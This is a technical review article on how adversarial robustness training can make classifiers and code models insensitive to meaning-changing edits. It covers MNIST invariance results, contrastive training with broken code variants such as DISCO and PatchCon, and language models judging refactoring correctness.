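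*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that gains stability by discarding information. It first turns every pixel black or white. Small changes rarely push a pixel past the midpoint, so they rarely affect the answer. But this step can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, and the classifier then gives both the same label.

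### Digits that changed while the label stayed

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, their algorithm found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the first image towards the second without exceeding the limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the algorithm's edits and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

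One of the classifiers they tested was mathematically proven to give at least 87% of the test digits their original label after any change within that limit. It gave the original label to 96% of the algorithm's 100 images, but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was valid, but the label it guaranteed was wrong for images that now showed a different digit.

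Ordinary classifiers did better on these images than adversarially trained ones. Of the digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, an undefended network got 51% right, while one adversarially trained with a limit of 0.3 got 16% right.

Even classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on digits whose label had changed, and the geometric argument does not easily explain harm at limits that small. The protection from training also did not extend to larger attacks. A classifier trained at a limit of 0.3 kept the right label for 92% of digits attacked at that limit, but for only 7% at 0.4. Training against small changes that preserve the correct label can therefore make a model less sensitive to larger changes that alter it, without making it robust to larger attacks.

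Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain how such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test data. One number, x₁, is always +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in nearly all the collected data. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that relies on x₂ is almost always right on the data, and no permitted attack changes its answer. It fails only when x₁ changes sign and x₂ does not, which rarely happens in the data. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels works like x₂, because it helps predict whether a digit is an 8 but does not make it one.

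Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the side effect on a small network and tried to remove it. They trained the network on 500 additional digits whose label had changed, using labels from ten people. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Adversarial examples | Digits whose label had changed |
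|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together undid more than half of the damage, but the network still did worse on changed digits than after ordinary training. The labels also had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues gave the undefended network the labels assigned by the generating algorithm, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%.

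### Counting changed tokens

The same problem would be worse for code if researchers measured edits by the number of changed tokens. The following function adds up prices and subtracts 10 from any total above 100.

```python
def amount_due(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 10
    return total
```

The variable `total` occurs six times, so renaming it to `s` changes six tokens and leaves the behaviour the same. Reversing the comparison, from `>` to `<`, changes one token and gives the discount to small orders instead of large ones. Any limit on the number of changed tokens that allows the renaming therefore also allows the reversal. A model trained with a limit of six tokens would have to describe the reversed version as giving a discount on large orders.

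A smaller limit does not help. Even a limit of one token allows the comparison to be reversed, and a limit of zero allows no edits. A model that was always right would count as wrong about this function at every limit above zero, because it would change its answer when the comparison changed. A smaller limit could help more with images of digits, because even when Tramèr and colleagues changed as few pixels as possible, their successful edits changed about 25 of the 784.

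Their simplified task also has a counterpart in code. In is_prime, the function's name, the loop and the remainder operation resemble x₂, because an attacker would have to change many tokens to remove them all. The comparison resembles x₁. Training a model to withstand any change of a few tokens would reward it for relying on the function's general look and ignoring the comparison.

### Rules instead of distances

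Most research on code avoids this trap because it limits the kind of edit, not its size. Let T be a list of rewriting rules, such as renaming a variable or turning a for-loop into a while-loop. The robust error becomes

robust error = E [ max over t in T of 1(f(t(x)) ≠ y) ]

If every rule in T preserves the correct answer, a model that is always right has a robust error of zero. Training then never requires the model to give a wrong answer, so reducing one of the two faults need not worsen the other.

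The proof about aligned distances does not rule this out. An aligned distance has to place every pair of inputs correctly, while a list of rules can leave out most equivalent programs as long as none of its rules changes the answer. Such rules are much easier to find for code than for images because programming languages have exact definitions.

The rewrite rules do have to preserve what the program does. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, used six rules, one of which replaces x += 1 with x = x + 1. In Python, this kind of rewrite is safe for numbers but not for lists, where the first form changes the existing list and the second creates a new one. If another variable refers to the old list, the program may behave differently. He, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to affect few of their programs, but on those programs the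 training would teach the model to ignore a real change in behavior.

### What the rules leave untaught

Correct rules do not ensure that a model notices incorrect programs. Suppose the training only minimises the distance between h(x) and h(t(x)), where h(x) is the vector for program x and t(x) is an equivalent program. An encoder can reach the minimum distance of zero by giving every program the same vector, which makes it completely insensitive to edits that change what a program does.

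To prevent this, contrastive training also pushes other programs away. He and colleagues process programs in batches and use the following loss for each program i, averaged over its rewritten copies p:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)) ]

Here z is a program's vector, sim is the cosine similarity divided by a constant, and j runs over everything else in the batch. The loss falls when a program's vector is closer to those of its rewritten copies than to the rest. An encoder that gives every program the same vector now has a high loss.

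But the rest of the batch consists of unrelated functions. If amount_due shares a batch with a function that parses dates and another that opens files, the encoder can separate them by topic. The version with the reversed comparison is not in the batch, so the loss is the same whether the encoder separates it from the original or gives both the same vector.

One of the method's six rules could even encourage insensitivity. It negates a condition and swaps its branches, and the encoder is trained to give both forms the same vector. The encoder could learn that the two changes cancel out, or it could ignore negation and branch order altogether. The loss does not distinguish between these solutions, but an encoder that ignores negation and branch order will also miss an edit that only negates the condition.

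He and colleagues also pair each function with itself, hiding a different 15% of its tokens each time. If the hidden token is the comparison in amount_due, the correct and reversed versions become the same text. An encoder that was completely unaffected by hiding tokens would therefore give both versions the same vector. The encoder is also trained to predict the hidden tokens, which works against this by rewarding sensitivity to detail. He and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have overlooked such pairs because small edits can change what code does.

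In one test, published in August 2026, CodeBERT had to find other Java programs that solved the same problem as a given program. Its score fell from 77.3 to 51.2 when the test programs were rewritten with every applicable rule. After the additional training, it scored 82.4 on the original programs and 59.3 on the rewritten ones. Across all tests of this kind, the training recovered a median of 30% of the loss.

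He and colleagues did not test behaviour-changing edits, so the results do not show whether the encoders became less sensitive to bugs. The better scores on unedited programs do not settle the question either, because those tests mainly ask an encoder to tell apart solutions to different problems. The authors claim only that their encoders handle this family of rewrites better, and they note that keeping the same output is not always correct. If a programmer renames a variable, for example, a completion should use the new name. They write the general requirement as

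g(T(x)) = M(g(x))

where T is now a single edit, g is the model, and M turns the old answer into the one that is correct after the edit. If the answer should stay the same, M changes nothing. An answer-changing edit fits the same equation, but someone has to supply M. He and colleagues leave training for this requirement to future work.

### Language models trained against both faults

Chen and colleagues measured both faults in language models and then trained against both. They used two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence implies another and whether two questions are duplicates. Their synonym attacks could replace any number of words and were meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. Their antonym attacks replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

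They compared ordinary training with two existing defences. A2T is a form of adversarial training, and SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, x_syn is a version of x with synonyms, and x_ant is a version with an antonym. The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. The penalty is now m for a model that gives every text the same vector, and also for one that separates topics but doesn't distinguish the antonym from a synonym.

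Each table cell gives the success rate of synonym attacks, followed by the success rate of antonym attacks. Lower is better for both.

| Training | BERT, implication | RoBERTa, implication | BERT, duplicates | RoBERTa, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% / 57% | 31% / 56% | 21% / 45% | 19% / 41% |
| A2T | 22% / 57% | 20% / 57% | 15% / 36% | 13% / 42% |
| SAFER | 11% / 63% | 10% / 67% | 5% / 50% | 5% / 46% |
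| Balanced | 26% / 34% | 28% / 33% | 16% / 16% | 17% / 13% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks, but it raised the success rate of antonym attacks in all four cases, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on unedited text stayed within two points of ordinary training, so a standard test would not have revealed the side effect.

The evidence against A2T is much weaker. Chen and colleagues describe models trained with either defence as more vulnerable to antonyms, but with A2T, antonym attacks succeeded one or two points more often against RoBERTa and less often against BERT, by nearly nine points on duplicate questions. The effect of training also depends on the type of edit. When the edits added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER made the models worse on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on implication.

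Part of SAFER's side effect may come from bad synonyms. Chen and colleagues chose words with similar vectors, but words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors too, because they occur in similar contexts. If some of the "synonyms" changed the correct answer, training taught the models to keep their answer when it should have changed. Well-chosen rewriting rules for code would avoid this problem, but a model could still become insensitive to edits outside the rules, as the digit classifiers did.

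The balanced method made both kinds of attack less successful than ordinary training did, so reducing one fault does not have to worsen the other. However, it protected much less against synonyms than SAFER did. The antonyms in training came from the same source as those in the test, so the results do not show whether the models would detect other changes of meaning.

### Two more results on code

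*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, March 2026) presents ENBECOME, a defence that needs no training. It makes 100 copies of a program, randomly changing the spelling of most identifiers in each, then runs the model on every copy and returns the most common answer. It reduced the average success rate of three attacks on a CodeBERT defect detector from 42% to 10%, while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

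ENBECOME also calculates how many identifiers an attacker can rename without changing the answer. Suppose a program has h identifiers, each copy leaves k of them alone, and the attacker has renamed r. The probability that a copy retains at least one of the attacker's names is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from h. The answer is safe if p_low − β × p_high > ½, where p_low and p_high are lower and upper estimates of the share of copies that get the correct answer. With h = 6, k = 1, p_low = 0.95 and p_high = 0.99, the answer is safe if the attacker renames two identifiers but not if he renames three. On average, Han and colleagues certified 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 of 8.20 for finding copied code. Their proof treats the respelled identifiers as completely hidden, although the method changes only some of their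 characters, so the guarantee may not hold exactly as stated.

This limit avoids the problem with counting tokens. Renaming total in amount_due counts as one change instead of six, and reversing the comparison is never within the limit, however high it is set, because > is not an identifier. The guarantee therefore never covers a program whose behaviour has changed.

The certified limit also doesn't measure whether the model reacts to a program whose behaviour has been changed, and Han and colleagues did not test any behaviour-changing edits. In their defect detection test, StarCoder had a higher average certified limit than GraphCodeBERT (1.74 identifiers against 1.43), even though it classified fewer functions correctly (49% against 63%). The vote could either reduce insensitivity or make it worse. Garbled names might make a model rely more on the operators, but if a fix makes the model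 only slightly less likely to predict "vulnerable", most of the copies will still get that label.

The other result concerns code search. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues compared 14 embedding models on 4,500 pairs of programs that behaved the same. They measured how far each rewrite moved a program's vector:

shift = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Models that were good at finding programs with the same function in another language had vectors that moved less when the researchers rewrote a program. Reorganising a program's helper functions shifted the vectors by an average of 5.5 in the better group and 11.5 in the worse one. Rewriting loops and conditions moved the vectors least in all the models.

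Sun and colleagues tested only behaviour-preserving edits, so their results don't show whether good search models also overlook changed conditions. They also compared existing models rather than testing a training method, so their finding is only a correlation. CodeR, the best model at finding equivalent programs, moved more under these edits than several weaker models.

Two of their models also appear in the search benchmark by Kapoor and Khan, which does contain broken programs. After the largest rewrites of loops and conditions, Qwen3-Embedding-8B shifted by 3.7 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large by 7.6. Qwen3 ranked a working program first almost twice as often as OpenAI's model did. The model that shifted less after harmless edits therefore did not make more mistakes about harmful ones, although two models are too few to establish a pattern.

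### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a code model against behaviour-preserving edits and then measured whether it overlooks more behaviour-changing ones. *SemRep* (2026) trains a code-editing model on equivalent programs and also uses behaviour-preserving edits to measure robustness. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) uses mutations that change behaviour, but to test how well models handle new functionality.

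Risse and Böhme came closest to testing whether training against adversarial examples makes insensitivity worse. They retrained detectors on edited functions in one experiment and tested detectors on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions in another, but the detectors in the second experiment had not been trained on edited functions. Testing the retrained detectors on the same pairs would show whether retraining makes them classify both versions the same way more often.

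However, vulnerability detection may not be the best task for this experiment. The fine-tuned models that Ding and colleagues tested already gave the same answer before and after nearly every patch, so they could hardly have become less sensitive. Output prediction would leave more room for a decline, because recent models often predict the original program's output correctly. Running the edited program gives the correct new output.

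## Training and prompting models to notice small changes

In ordinary contrastive training, an encoder never has to distinguish `amount_due` from the version with the reversed comparison, because the two never appear in the same batch. The most direct remedy is to add the broken version to the batch as a hard negative, a near-identical example that the model must learn to tell apart from the original. Other remedies leave the model unchanged and give it more information, such as the code from before the edit.

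### Pulling together and pushing apart

This kind of training needs three versions of each program. For `is_prime`, they could be the original, an equivalent copy with d renamed to k, and a broken copy with the condition negated. The encoder turns them into the vectors h, h⁺ and h⁻. An early version for code is DISCO, a small encoder that Ding, Buratti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts*, trained with this loss:

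loss = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σₙ ( exp(sim(h, hₙ⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(h, hₙ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, n runs over the programs in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.05 in DISCO, that magnifies small differences. The top of the fraction grows as the original moves closer to its equivalent copy. The bottom contains the same term, plus one for the original's broken copy and one for each copy of every other program.

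Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.95 to the renamed copy, 0.99 to the negated copy and 0.20 to an unrelated function that parses dates. The date parser's term is about 0.0000003 times as large as the renamed copy's, so if the batch contained only the renamed copy and the date parser, the loss would be almost zero and the encoder would have little to learn. Adding the negated copy, whose term is 2.2 times as large as the renamed copy's, raises the loss to 1.17. If training lowers the negated copy's similarity to 0.75, the loss falls to 0.02. An encoder that ignores the operator and gives all three versions the same vector can't reduce the loss below log 2, or 0.69.

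DISCO makes its broken copies using rules based on known types of security flaw. The rules shrink a data type, remove the initial value of a pointer, delete a check, change a comparison, swap one variable for another or alter the arguments of a call. DISCO makes the equivalent copies by renaming and by reordering declarations. The rules do not guarantee that every broken copy behaves differently from the original, although Ding and colleagues expect it to. For example, the rules allow == to become <= in `is_prime`, which does not change what the function does. Training on that pair would teach the model to represent two equivalent programs differently, which would encourage oversensitivity.

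The table shows what each part of the training contributed. REVEAL and CodeXGLUE test vulnerability detection, and POJ-104 tests whether an encoder can find other solutions to the same programming problem.

| Training | REVEAL, F1 | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | POJ-104, retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden tokens | 36.9% | 61.8% | 83.3% |
| With equivalent copies | 42.6% | 64.4% | 82.4% |
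| With equivalent and broken copies | 44.2% | 63.6% | 82.7% |

The broken copies helped on REVEAL but not on CodeXGLUE. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of functions that REVEAL, unlike CodeXGLUE, contains in both faulty and fixed versions. The POJ-104 score hardly changed, so there is no sign that the broken copies made the encoder worse at recognising equivalent programs. But none of these tests scored the two versions of a function as a pair, so they measure the gain in sensitivity only indirectly.

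Its successor, *CONCORD* (Ding, Pujar and colleagues, 2023), added more rules for making both equivalent and broken copies. One rule makes an equivalent copy by negating a condition and swapping its branches. On its own, this rule could teach an encoder to ignore negation. CONCORD also makes broken copies by changing only the comparison, and an encoder that ignored the comparison would wrongly place those next to the original.

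Further training with this method improved existing code models at finding equivalent programs, from 82.7% to 89.3%, and at detecting bugs, from an F1 score of 53.1% to 60.6%. The models therefore became more sensitive to bugs without becoming less stable. The method also trains the encoder to predict the structure of the code, so the hard negatives may not account for all of the improvement.

### Learning from real patches

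Artificial bugs may differ from the mistakes programmers make. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) instead used security patches as hard negatives. It trained CodeBERT further to give similar vectors to two safe functions or two vulnerable ones, and different vectors to a vulnerable function and either an unrelated safe function or its own patched version.

The loss has three parts:

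loss = L_class + λ (L_pos + L_neg)

L_class is the ordinary error on each function's label. L_pos has the same form as the contrastive loss above and pulls together functions with the same label. L_neg is the average, over all pairs with different labels, of

w × log(1 + exp((sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) − m)/τ))

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two functions' vectors. This penalty is small while their similarity is well below the margin m and rises steadily above it. The weight w is 2 for a function and its own patch and 1 for unrelated functions. Lu and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so the contrastive terms only supplement the labels.

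Unlike DISCO, PatchCon trains its model to give functions similar representations if they share a label, even if they do entirely different things. Its training includes no rewrites that preserve a function's behavior, and Lu and colleagues did not test the model on any, so nobody knows whether renaming a variable would change its predictions more often than CodeBERT's.

The data came from 4,314 pairs of vulnerable and patched Linux kernel functions, with 432 pairs in the test set. The table compares PatchCon with plain CodeBERT and two earlier contrastive methods, SCL-CVD and DELTA, which Lu and colleagues retrained on the same data. SCL-CVD does not use patch pairs, while DELTA uses them but gives them no extra weight. The last column shows how often a detector was right when it classified the two versions of a function differently.

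| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 78% |
| SCL-CVD | 15.1% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 4.2% | 78% |
| DELTA | 20.6% | 46.5% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 77% |
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% | 73% |

PatchCon classified far more pairs correctly than the other three detectors, but it still gave both versions the same verdict in 55% of pairs, and its reversed verdicts rose to 12%. It improved because it gave the two versions different verdicts more often. When its verdicts differed, they were no more likely to be correct than those of the other detectors.

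Lu and colleagues also compared PatchCon with Vul-RAG, a system that gives GPT-4o information about past flaws and their fixes. Vul-RAG got 29% of pairs right on a different test set. On the 59 pairs in both test sets, PatchCon got 37% right and Vul-RAG got 29%.

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by adding each one in turn and then removing some from the finished model.

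| Version | Both right |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.9% |
| Trained on pairs, with the label error only | 9.0% |
| The same, reading up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512 | 23.8% |
| The same, with the contrastive loss and equal weights | 27.1% |
| PatchCon, with double weight for patch pairs | 32.6% |
| PatchCon without patch pairs | 7.2% |
| PatchCon without unrelated pairs of different labels | 14.4% |
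| PatchCon without pairs of the same label | 27.5% |

Removing the patch pairs cut the score almost to CodeBERT's. But more than half of the total gain came from training on pairs and giving the model more of each function, before Lu and colleagues added any contrastive loss. A moderate extra weight helped, but a weight of 4 lowered the score to 17.4%. The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

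PatchCon was most useful for small edits. When a patch changed only one or two lines, PatchCon got 33% of pairs right and DELTA got 19%. When a patch changed more than ten lines, the two did about equally well. In one example, adding a condition that stops the kernel from using a dead object lowered PatchCon's vulnerability score from 0.74 to 0.26. In another, adding a missing null pointer check left the score at about 0.998.

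The skill carried over poorly to new flaws. Many kernel flaws affect several functions, so the test set included some functions whose flaw had also appeared in training. PatchCon got 37% of the pairs with these flaws right, but only 24% of the pairs with flaws that were not in the training data. Lu and colleagues then tested it on 111 pairs from flaws published in May 2025, more than a year after the latest flaw in the training data.

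| Detector | Both right | Reversed | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL-CVD | 15 pairs | 3 pairs | 93 pairs |
| DELTA | 14 pairs | 2 pairs | 95 pairs |
| PatchCon | 18 pairs | 12 pairs | 81 pairs |

Lu and colleagues rank PatchCon first because it got the most pairs right, though they advise caution because there were so few pairs. Subtracting the reversed verdicts, however, leaves PatchCon with a net score of 5%, half that of the other two, and a split of 18 correct pairs to 12 reversed ones could easily arise by chance. On new flaws, PatchCon changed its verdict more often than the others, but the results don't show that it could identify the safe version.

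PatchCon has one practical advantage over most of the remedies that follow: it needs only the function itself, without an earlier version or a test suite. It takes about 23 milliseconds per function. But Lu and colleagues have not tested it on ordinary functions. On those, the detectors that Risse and Böhme trained on patch pairs did about ten points worse than those trained on ordinary data.

### Training on generated look-alikes

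Patches exist only for code that someone has repaired. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate contrasting programs from a single original. They define four types of pair:

| Type | Looks like the original | Does the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes |
| II | No | Yes |
| III | No | No |
| IV | Yes | No |

Type IV is the hard negative, a program the language model writes when told to keep the style of the code but change its function. Li and colleagues ran every generated program on the original's test cases. They kept programs meant to be equivalent only if their outputs matched the original's, and programs meant to differ only if they ran successfully and gave different outputs. This check avoids DISCO's risk of pushing equivalent mutants away from the original.

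They produced about 6,200 training programs and 2,400 test programs from POJ-104, then fine-tuned BGE-M3, a general embedding model. They counted two programs as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.6. The table gives F1 scores.

| Type | Before training | Trained on POJ-104 | Trained on the generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| II | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
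| III | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| IV | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The untrained model's perfect scores for Types I and II mean little, because it classified nearly every pair as equivalent. The scores are more informative after training, when the model rejected most of the non-equivalent look-alikes and still accepted the equivalent programs. This is the clearest evidence from any of these training methods that a model can become more sensitive without becoming oversensitive. Training a larger model on programs generated from HumanEval had the same effect, raising its Type IV score from 0.39 to 0.98 without lowering its scores for Types I and II.

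However, the test programs came from the same generator and instructions as the training programs, so these scores do not show whether the skill carries over to other edits. Li and colleagues did find small gains on other tasks. For example, adding the generated programs to ordinary fine-tuning raised a code retrieval score from 42.3% to 43.4%.

Li and colleagues also set a loose standard for "looks like the original". They accepted any program that scored above 0.4 on CodeBLEU, which compares the words, structure and data flow of two programs on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example of a Type IV program scored 0.45. A mutant with one changed operator would usually be far closer to the original, and they did not test the embeddings on single-edit mutants like those in ExecRetrieval.

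### Showing the model both versions

If the code from before the edit is available, a model can compare the two versions directly instead of having to remember or guess what correct code would look like. However, it may then treat every difference as important.

Shu and colleagues show how serious that risk can be. They gave language models a program and its mutant and asked whether the two were semantically equal, defined as giving the same output for the same input. They also fine-tuned small encoders to answer the same question. The shares below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of pairs of each kind.

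| Model | Language | Equivalent mutants recognised | Behaviour-changing mutants recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | Java | 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4, prompted | C | 5% | 98% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | Java | 64% | 99% |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | C | 97% | 88% |

Comparing two versions of a program made GPT-4 oversensitive to edits instead of insensitive. It missed almost no changes in behaviour, but only because it called nearly every pair different. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its F1 score for Java, averaged over the two classes, only from 54% to 56%.

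Fine-tuning helped much more, at least on mutants of the same few programs. Shu and colleagues sorted 129 of the fine-tuned models' mistakes by cause. The largest group, 37 mistakes, involved operators such as `--`, which subtracts one from a variable as a side effect. In one C program, the mutant subtracted one from a distance before storing it, and the model judged the mutant equivalent to the original. Another 32 mistakes occurred where the model had to keep track of a value that an earlier line had determined.

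Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on a related task, detecting incorrect refactorings. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and programming tools that do it automatically sometimes make errors. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 such errors in Java from three popular tools. In 185 of them the new program did not compile, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently.

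One of the 41 came from moving a method called m, with its text unchanged, from class B to its subclass C. The method calls super.k(), which runs the parent class's version of k. After the move, the parent is B instead of A, so the program prints 20 instead of 10.

Gheyi and colleagues showed each model both programs and asked whether the new one compiled and behaved the same. A claim that behaviour had changed counted only if the model also wrote a test that ran on both versions and gave different results. A model therefore could not score well by calling everything different, as GPT-4 had done with the mutants.

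In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B each proved 38 of the 41 changes on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B each proved 40. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, proved only 6. For the moved method, GPT-5.4 explained that `super` now referred to a different class and wrote a test that expected 10.

To check for oversensitivity, Gheyi and colleagues added 50 correct refactorings. GPT-5.4 accepted 48 of them and GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43. GPT-5.4 could reason before answering in this check but not in the main test, so its two results are not strictly comparable. Adding comments, unused variables and other harmless code to the original programs made little difference, and GPT-5.4 still proved 37 of the 41 changes.

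These are the best results of any remedy here, but the conditions were favourable. The original programs had at most 28 lines, and most of the errors came from public bug reports that the models may have seen in training. The results also depended on the settings. At a temperature of zero, GPT-5.4 proved only 24 of the 41 changes and described 15 of the others as harmless.

In larger projects, the two full versions may not fit into a prompt together. Gheyi and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines and the code around them for 44 refactorings in real Java projects. It answered "unknown" for 18 of them, usually because the effect of the change depended on code outside the prompt. This is better than guessing, but the programmer still does not know whether the refactoring changed the program's behavior.

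### Letting the program decide

Where the code can run, a test that gives different results on the two versions shows that their behaviour differs, without relying on anyone's reading of the code. Such tests can be short. Gheyi and colleagues wrote one for each of the 41 changes in behaviour, averaging 15 lines.

Finding the right test is the difficult part. Gheyi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers' test suites often don't exercise the methods a refactoring changed. SafeRefactor, a conventional tool, generates tests for the methods both versions share and compares the results. A language model can instead read the two versions and write a test that targets a suspected difference.

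Running a model's tests can refute its false alarms, but cannot reveal a change that it did not test for. Over five attempts at the 41 changes, GPT-5.4 failed 20 times. In six of those failures, it flagged a change but wrote a test that did not compile or did not expose the change, and a programmer could respond by asking for another test. In ten others, it classified the behaviour as unchanged and so wrote no test.

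Tests can also be oversensitive if they check too much. Both correct refactorings that GPT-5.4 rejected came with a test that used reflection, a feature that lets a program inspect its own structure, to read a field that other code would not normally access. The tests found a difference, but users of the program would not notice it.

This method cannot address many of the failures in vulnerability detection. A function from the Linux kernel may not run on its own, and the input that triggers a flaw may be one that only an attacker would construct. A difference in behaviour between two versions also does not show which one is right, since fixes and new bugs both change what a program does. To tell a fix from a bug, a programmer needs a test with the correct result or a description of what the code should do.
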